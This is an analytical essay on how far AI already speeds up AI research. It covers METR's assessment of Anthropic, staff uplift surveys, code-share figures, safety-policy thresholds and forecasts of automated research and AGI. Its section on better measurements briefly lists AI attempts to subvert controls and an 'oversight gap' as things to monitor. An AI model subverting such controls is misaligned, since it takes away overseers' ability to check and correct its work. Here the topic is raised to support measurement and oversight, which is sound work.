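Even a very strong main factor doesn't show that one ability needs another. Suppose that a model's score on each of ten tests is

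$$x_i = c + e_i$$

where $c$ is the effect of the money, data and computing power behind the model, and $e_i$ is a separate random influence on test $i$. No ability helps with any other. If $c$ varies five times as much as each $e_i$ (in variance), the correlation between any two tests is $5/6 \approx 0.83$. The single summary score that best captures the differences between models then accounts for

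$$\frac{1 + 9 \times 5/6}{10} = 0.85$$

of the total variance. This is the same 85%, although the abilities in the example are completely independent of one another.

Similarly, children's height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words won't make the child taller. With language models, the common cause may be that richer companies improve all the abilities they care about at once.

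The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. If all the companies had similar resources, so that $c$ varied only as much as each $e_i$, the correlation between tests would fall to 0.5 and the summary score would account for 55% of the variance. Abilities will look more closely linked when tiny old models are compared alongside the latest ones than when only the latest are compared.

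Abilities may still depend on one another. Reading helps with nearly every test, and a researcher who can't reason about statistics will misread experiments. Finding such links requires changing one ability and measuring the effect on the others. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 are a step toward such a test, but they involve a broad model with weaker research skill, while the dispute is about whether a model can be strong at research without being broad. The limits might also block requests without removing the skill.

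The correlation is more useful for predicting what companies are likely to build. As long as they train broad models and improve many abilities together, the first system that can do all of AI research will probably be good at many other things, though not necessarily at whole jobs. Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, met its standard for employees (*Our latest work*, 2026).

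### What partial automation can do

If every step in a piece of research must succeed, one weak step can spoil it. Coey's *On Jaggedness* models an AI system's ability to work alone in this way. If the system has a chance $q_i$ of completing step $i$, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing them all is the product of the $q_i$.

For example, four of OpenAI's success rates are 43% for building infrastructure, 35% for launching a run, 79% for monitoring it and 58% for analysis. Their product is about 7%. Perfect monitoring would raise it only to 9%, while perfect launching would raise it to 20%. Real projects differ because agents can retry and people can step in, but the example shows why a high average success rate isn't enough for an agent to work alone.

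Coey also suggests that the steps AI does badly will matter less over time, because people can reorganise work into sequences of steps that AI does well. An AI company might replace a few carefully chosen experiments with thousands of cheap ones that a program can score. This would still require judgement, but a few people might be able to supply it.

Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people then refine the promising ones. The agents cost about \$4 an hour, compared with the \$150 an hour the project paid its human researchers. In a related experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable but had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten bad behaviours, close to the 72% scored by the version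 Anthropic released. A system can therefore improve a more capable one in a limited respect, as long as someone has defined what counts as an improvement.

Partial automation can also be enough to cross a company's safety threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates High for self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework. In an OpenAI survey that resembles the test for that level, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, Infobae reports. The survey was small and covered only OpenAI's own staff. The rating doesn't depend on whether the model is general or can choose a research question.

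The work that still needs people limits how much such a system can speed up research as a whole. The severity of this limit depends on whether progress requires open-ended research or mainly better results on goals companies have already set. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by researchers behind the conference-paper experiment, treats this as unresolved. It points out that some past bottlenecks became apparent only late, such as the need for good training environments and enough electricity to run data centres. If getting past a future bottleneck requires recognising that the current goals are wrong, agents that can only pursue those goals will leave that part to people.

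## How much AI already speeds up AI development

AI systems that can't complete a research project alone can still speed up the people who use them. There are four common ways to say by how much, and for one company, Anthropic, they give very different numbers:

| Measure | Figure for Anthropic | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | over 80% | May 2026 |
| Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" | 26% | August 2026 |
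| Uplift reported by staff (how much more they get done with AI) | about 12 times | October 2026 |
| Acceleration (rate of progress in model capability, divided by the earlier rate) | about 2 times | October 2026 |

All four figures could be correct, because they measure different things. Only the last measures how fast AI is improving, and it doesn't show how much of the change is due to AI.

### Code written by AI

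AI's contribution is easiest to count in code. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its shared codebase in May. Its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. AI generates half of new code at Google, according to a company figure that Chan and colleagues cite.

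AI can write a large share of the code while barely speeding up development. Suppose engineers write as much code as before, and AI adds four times that amount in extra tests and one-off scripts. AI's share is then 80%, but the engineers' own work goes no faster. A function also counts the same toward the share whether the engineer specified every detail or asked for it in one sentence.

If Claude writes 80% of eight times the old amount, it writes 6.4 times as much code as the engineers used to write in total. Much of this must be code that nobody would have written before, and its value is hard to judge.

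Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, asks what the eightfold increase implies for research. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as a line written before 2025. Every economic model he tries then implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. A standard production function shows how such a result can arise:

$$Y = C^{\,a} N^{\,1-a}$$

$Y$ is research output, $C$ is code, $N$ is all other work, and $a$ is the share of a researcher's time that goes to coding. In this model, the best division of time stays the same when coding gets faster, so $N$ doesn't change. Eight times as much code therefore raises output by a factor of $8^a$, which is 2.3 for $a = 0.4$ and 1.5 for $a = 0.2$.

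The result depends heavily on the assumption about code quality. If the new code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful amount has risen only fourfold, and with $a = 0.4$ output rises by a factor of 1.7. Kwa says the conclusion is his personal opinion and that others at METR disagree.

### Work that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work.

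Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model might rate a similar model's work too highly, or miss a decision that a researcher made in conversation and never wrote down. If such biases were constant, they would distort the level of the ratings more than the trend. But a change in the rating model, or in how staff record their work, could distort the trend too.

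A share of the work is also different from a share of the progress. Suppose the 26% is a share of researchers' time and that Claude's part now takes no human time at all. If nothing else changed, the formula for partial automation would give a speed-up of only

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

If AI has sped up Anthropic's research by more than this, much of the gain must come from AI helping people with work they still lead.

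### What staff report

A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 is still the best reason to distrust self-reports. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

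Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract of a study in which tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, developers took 119 minutes with it but thought they had taken 80. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

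The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are far stronger and the developers knew their code unusually well. In February 2026, METR reported follow-up data that pointed towards a speed-up, but it did not consider the data a reliable measure of the speed-up's size. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks for which they most wanted it, so the remaining tasks would make AI look less useful than it was.

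Surveys avoid this problem but bring back the errors of self-report. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced. The two can differ greatly. A researcher who gets a set of charts in ten minutes instead of a working day makes charts almost 50 times as fast, but if she would otherwise have managed with one rough plot, the charts add little value. METR calls surveys "flawed but useful" and says their most severe problem is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

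Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains with each generation of models. For Claude Opus 4.5, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x, which suggests that a few people gave very high answers. The LessWrong user wunan didn't believe these figures, partly because of METR's trial.

The figure for Claude Mythos Preview was about four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. It calls this very unlikely.

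By October 2026, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it sped up their work about 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, it would mean that each of them finished a year's unaided work every month.

The October figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's gain doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount.

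### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about 15 interviews. Their combined time equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

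Anthropic shared a great deal of internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, code counts, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this index, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

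The confidence interval applies to one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Unreleased models also raise the estimate. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public can't use. Three of these finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the public models alone could show one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out. The internal models do make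 that reading harder to defend, but results at the end of a trend have a large effect on its slope, and outsiders can't check the results for these models.

After weighing all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it is less likely that their expectations biased the conclusion.

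According to METR, the estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, or because the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes it harder to measure differences between the newest models.

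### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the present rate is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and AI's part is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$$

Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence readers would need to check it.

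METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration, but a company could also speed up by hiring better researchers or giving them more chips for experiments.

METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If AI accounted for 30% of the increase then and 80% now, and the total increase stayed at 0.9, the contribution from other causes would have fallen from 0.63 to 0.18. Either those causes faded as AI's contribution grew, or progress has sped up again during the year and the single figure of 1.9 doesn't show it.

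So far, AI contributes mainly as an assistant. METR reports that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". This is consistent with the calculation based on the 26% figure, in which the work Claude leads could explain only a modest speed-up.

METR also looked for anything that would stop progress over the next 12 months, including shortages of ideas, data, or computing power for training and experiments. It found no significant bottleneck, but it is not confident in that result because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

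### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, the full report was about 100 pages long. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

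Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could give competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a reasonable concern if the details describe new methods. It is less clear why it should apply to every estimate of how much faster Anthropic's algorithms are improving, since knowing a growth rate doesn't show a competitor how to achieve it.

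METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that even with access to the full evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

METR's independence was also limited in other ways. Midway through, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divides computing power between capability and safety research. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

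### From twelvefold uplift to doubled progress

For several reasons, AI would not improve 12 times as fast even if the employees' estimates were accurate and each of them did 12 times as much.

Faster coding and analysis don't shorten the wait for a training run. People answering a poll are likely to think of their own work rather than the time their project spent in a queue.

Research also needs computing power. In the production function from Whitfill and Wu, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a twelvefold increase in labour with no extra chips raises research effort by a factor of

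$$\frac{2}{1 + 1/12} \approx 1.85$$

With an elasticity of 1, the factor is $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$.

Part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. Suppose that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from research and half from growth in training computing power, and that the two add together. The two elasticities then give these rates of overall progress:

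| Elasticity | Research effort, compared with no AI | Overall progress, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

In this simple model, a real twelvefold gain in labour is compatible with METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled, so staff may not be exaggerating. Their estimates could still be too high, because a much smaller gain in labour could also double progress if labour could more easily replace computing power.

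The two figures also cover different periods. Staff's estimate of 12 times is for the best model they had in October, but the measured acceleration covers the year since October 2025. For much of that year, staff used weaker models and reported smaller gains. Any effect of the newest model on research will appear mostly in models that Anthropic hasn't finished yet.

Even so, METR's 2025 trial shows that self-reports can be wrong about the direction of an effect as well as its size. The 12-times figure is more reasonably treated as a sign that staff find each new model much more useful than the last.

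### Rates at other companies

OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. Its internal version of the ECI has recently risen about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch AI's index, which showed no recent speed-up as of August. The two indexes use different data, so the ratio is only a rough comparison.

Anthropic can have accelerated without the field as a whole accelerating as much. Suppose the best score from any company rises by 15 points a year throughout, while one company's own best score goes from rising 8 points a year to rising 15. That company has accelerated by a factor of 1.9, but the frontier is moving no faster. METR's figure is 1.4 with all developers included, so something like this may explain part of the difference.

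Epoch AI also looks only at public models. If Anthropic's unreleased models are well ahead of its released ones, an index of public models will show an acceleration late. But METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so there is no equally detailed outside estimate for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### Whether companies have crossed their thresholds

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the ability to make two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. The company assesses where it stands relative to this threshold in regular risk reports, two of which METR has reviewed.

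The first report, from February 2026, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions and coarse answer options, and it counted one missing answer as a "no". It also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted that the risk was very low because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research.

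Much of Anthropic's evidence wasn't public in this case either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey itself as nonpublic evidence.

By August, it was unclear whether AI had already doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. In its public risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

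METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

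Ajeya Cotra went further after reading her colleagues' assessment. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold set in its safety policy. METR's estimate of 1.9 is slightly below the threshold of two, but it compares current progress with a later period than the threshold does. If progress between 2018 and 2024 was just 5% slower than between March 2024 and October 2025, the current rate would be twice the 2018–2024 rate. Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up around 2024 makes this likely.

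There are also reasons to think Anthropic has not crossed the threshold of two. If only the acceleration caused by AI counts, the factor falls from 1.9 to about 1.7 on METR's baseline. If the figure for all developers is closer to the truth, the factor is 1.4 before that adjustment. Two is in the middle of the plausible estimates, so whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on choices that the policy would have to settle.

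In his November statement, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its pace and where it stands against the policy.

OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra in self-improvement doesn't mean that the company's research is speeding up more than Anthropic's, because a model can be as useful as an added engineer well before overall progress doubles in speed. The speed condition for OpenAI's Critical level is much harder to meet. It requires a fivefold speedup, and even the highest figure that METR considers plausible for Anthropic is three times the earlier rate.

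### Better measurements

Besides the limits of benchmarks, Chan and colleagues point to a lack of data on the consequences of automation, such as whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do, or how often AI's mistakes get past human reviewers. They propose metrics to fill these gaps:

| What is unknown | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Whether safety research speeds up as much as capability research | tests of AI research skill, staff surveys, randomised comparisons of people and AI |
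| Whether people still have effective oversight of the research | use of AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, what AI systems have permission to do, attempts by AI to subvert controls, later reviews of how well oversight worked |
| How much research AI does in practice | number of researchers, division of computing power, share of spending that goes to capital |

Records of how researchers spend their time would help explain the twelvefold uplift. If staff spent less time coding and more time waiting for experiments, that would support the idea that computing power limits the gain. If they spent the time reviewing Claude's work instead, higher output might come with a growing risk that they miss mistakes.

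The oversight metrics address a different danger from speed. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap, because agents leave detailed logs and give researchers more time to check them. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more work than people can review and researchers lose touch with the details. No single metric shows which is happening, but it would be concerning if a company let AI make more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in AI's work.

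Data on how companies divide their computing power would supply what has been missing since Anthropic withdrew from that part of METR's assessment. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect these data confidentially, along with the capital share, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and incidents of subversion. Governments could then publish industry totals. This would avoid part of the conflict over redactions, because officials could see a company's data without revealing them to its competitors. Industry totals would still hide a rapid acceleration at one company if the others were slowing down.

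Chan and colleagues consider headcount, computing power and capital share relatively easy to record. Randomised comparisons are the best way to measure how much of a gain is due to AI, but they take much more effort. METR's follow-up suggests they will also become harder to run, since researchers who depend on AI may refuse to work without it, even for an experiment.

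## Forecasts of automated research and of general AI

METR's assessment of Anthropic led several forecasters to change their dates within days. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. That spring, a panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had given a median date of 2050 for AGI. The first forecast covers an AI company's research and the second covers nearly every office job, but the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

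thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists several things that people mean by "timelines". They may mean the time until an AI system has some ability, until it changes the physical world, until people have no real part in AI research, or until human decisions can no longer affect the outcome.

### What each forecast requires

Two of the AI Futures Project's milestones, the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher, concern AI research alone. A broader milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project assumes in its dates that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause or a new law could delay the milestones without proving the forecasters wrong.

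Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has two questions about general AI, each with a fixed list of tests that does not include AI research. For "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a version of the Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school-leaving mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The "first general" AI must pass a harder Turing test, answer questions in many subjects, write programs and assemble a model car.

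The Forecasting Research Institute sets a much broader requirement. Its AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave 80%. Combining the two answers gives roughly

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

or a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so without the assumption the median date would be later still.

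*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The 69-year difference shows how strongly the wording of a question can affect the answer.

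Some individual forecasters use definitions in between. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the "powerful AI" that Anthropic expected by then would have to automate AI research and nearly all the scientific work that people can do remotely in most fields.

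| Milestone | Breadth | Physical work | Central date | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | coding at an AI company | no | November 2027 to January 2030, depending on the forecaster | August 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | all AI research | no | 2027 | November 2026 |
| TED-AI | virtually all cognitive tasks | no | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | four tests | no | August 2028 | July 2026 |
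| Metaculus, "first general" | four harder tests | yes | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Astral Codex Ten, AGI | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | no | 2034 | 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | every mainly non-physical occupation | no | 2050, if before 2100 | spring 2026 |
| AI Impacts, all tasks | every task | yes | 2047 | 2023 |
| AI Impacts, all occupations | every occupation | yes | 2116 | 2023 |

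Some differences in the table reflect disagreement about how fast AI will improve, not just different definitions. TED-AI is about as broad as the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI and must reach a higher level, yet its forecasters give it about even odds two decades earlier. The panel answered before METR's report came out, but one report is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

### From coding to research to other work

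The AI Futures Project's model centers on effective compute, the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in software. The forecasters first estimate how much effective compute training an automated coder would take. They then estimate how AI's research judgement improves as effective compute grows, and how much this speeds up research.

Originally, the first step depended on METR's time horizons. The forecasters chose the horizon an automated coder would need and extended the trend until it got there. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The models' horizons were doubling faster than he had expected, but he had also cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.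 With a steady doubling time of four months, that cut alone saves

$$4 \times \log_2 3 \approx 6.3 \text{ months}$$

Perhaps a third of his revision therefore came from moving the finish line.

By August, the forecasters no longer wanted to rely on horizons alone, because nobody knew which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other measures: the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies).

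In the simplest version of the uplift method, the speed-up beyond normal, $u - 1$, doubles every $d$ months. The time until it reaches the level of an automated coder is

$$T = d \log_2\!\left(\frac{u_{\text{AC}} - 1}{u_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Going from 2 to 20 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.2, the upper end of the range METR found in its follow-up to the 2025 trial, the date would be a year later. METR thought that range was too low.

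The forecasters guessed how much revenue a company would earn once it had an automated coder. The leading developer's revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he chose the parameters for all three, and the forecasters admit that their existing views may have influenced such choices. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent.

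The step from coding to research depends on judgement. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, raised his estimate of how fast AI's judgement improves after seeing an unfinished evaluation by P-Zero Research. According to the third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, Claude Opus 5 performed as well as expert humans in the preliminary results. But the evaluation used only tasks with checkable answers, and agents do worst at open-ended research.

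Once AI does all the research, progress depends mainly on the feedback loop between software and research. In August, the AI Futures Project slowed this loop in the model by simulating the training of each new system. Halstead also adjusted the results by hand. For example, he gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would make the step from automated coder to TED-AI take at least six months.

The model has implied very different lags. Its December 2025 version put the automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to 一色 (2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article in the Japanese trade press. That lag of just over three years runs from automated coding to systems far beyond AGI, so the lag between a superhuman AI researcher and TED-AI would be only part of it. The November 2026 forecasts put those two milestones within months of each other, much as *AI 2027*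 did in 2025.

### The November 2026 revision

METR's result surprised Lifland and his co-authors, who took it to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected less, a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

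Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. Lifland and colleagues reached their new dates by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Continue the growth in research tasks that Claude automates at Anthropic | late 2027 |
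| Continue the growth in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

In the last method, the forecasters ran the model many times with different parameters and discarded the runs that didn't fit. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research judgement of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the poor judgement agents showed in the two rejected conference papers. The dates became later when the forecasters also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2-fold.

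Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so an error in METR's estimate or in the staff surveys would affect several of them at once. The people who interpret the data also aren't very independent of one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls them "a small world" and says many of their premises remain hotly contested.

thezvi takes the evidence seriously but does not accept the new dates, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Still, thezvi would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

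### How earlier forecasts turned out

Kokotajlo has a longer record than most forecasters. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader could mistake it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. The newsletter's author helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, so this is a friendly judgement.

The project has also graded *AI 2027* itself. It first estimated that progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Revenue was at 80% of the predicted level, and one of the graders replied that it had since overtaken the prediction.

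By August 2026, the forecasters put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. They also listed some failed predictions. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as the scenario predicted, and one survey showed no rise in public attention to AI.

In November, the forecasters concluded that AI's contribution to progress, or uplift, was five months ahead of the scenario. It had previously been the measure furthest behind. Nobody can observe uplift directly, and the project had already lowered its estimate of how much existed when the scenario began. A grade that depends on such estimates can change a lot when they are revised, even if nothing else has changed.

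Lifland's forecasts show how hard it is to correct for known errors. An earlier model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he distrusted it and chose 2030. In August he thought his caution had been justified, but three months later he brought his median for a more demanding milestone forward by about three years.

### What AI researchers expect to follow

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about what they thought automated research would do. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

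Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make the other risks worse. In 17 interviews, people worried that institutions would be unable to keep up. Six interviewees mentioned the concentration of power, and six mentioned the loss of jobs or of any important role for people.

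The researchers agreed much less about whether progress would become explosive. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a constraint and five mentioned data. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research. Academics were more likely to see major obstacles, such as the need for ideas that no current model could produce.

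Each group had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers pointed to their first-hand experience of rapid progress, and some said that academics treat the subject as disreputable. They also said that strong believers often leave academia to join the leading companies. More sceptical participants said these companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors.

Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer about release, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and four expected public release. One company researcher thought AI firms would still want to trade with the rest of the world, because the firms have "incredibly less domain expertise in every other field apart from AI". If that is right, automating AI research would not by itself give a company the knowledge it needs to automate everything else.

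The interviews are better evidence of the range of arguments than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. They used Claude to classify the interviewees' positions on the main questions. The interviews took place more than a year before METR's report.

Several participants proposed as a milestone the progress from tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is now about 40 hours, but a model can reach that horizon without being able to run a 40-hour research project alone.

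### Reasons to expect later dates

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, by the economist Tadepalli (2026), is the most direct reply to the November forecasts. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings at first. He mainly objects that faster AI research inside Anthropic is no evidence of how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would become TED-AI. People who expect AGI late often think this step will be slow because data from other fields is hard to collect, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds.

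Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of computing power for experiments would make progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks some increase in that growth rate is very likely, because a company has a reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive.

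Tadepalli uses the same model to check what staff have reported. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up only 40% of the staff, or 30% of the team's computing power, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

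This is a useful check because people had to compare AI with something they value. But it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and OpenAI may gain less from AI than Anthropic does. Tadepalli himself thinks the true speed-up was somewhat higher.

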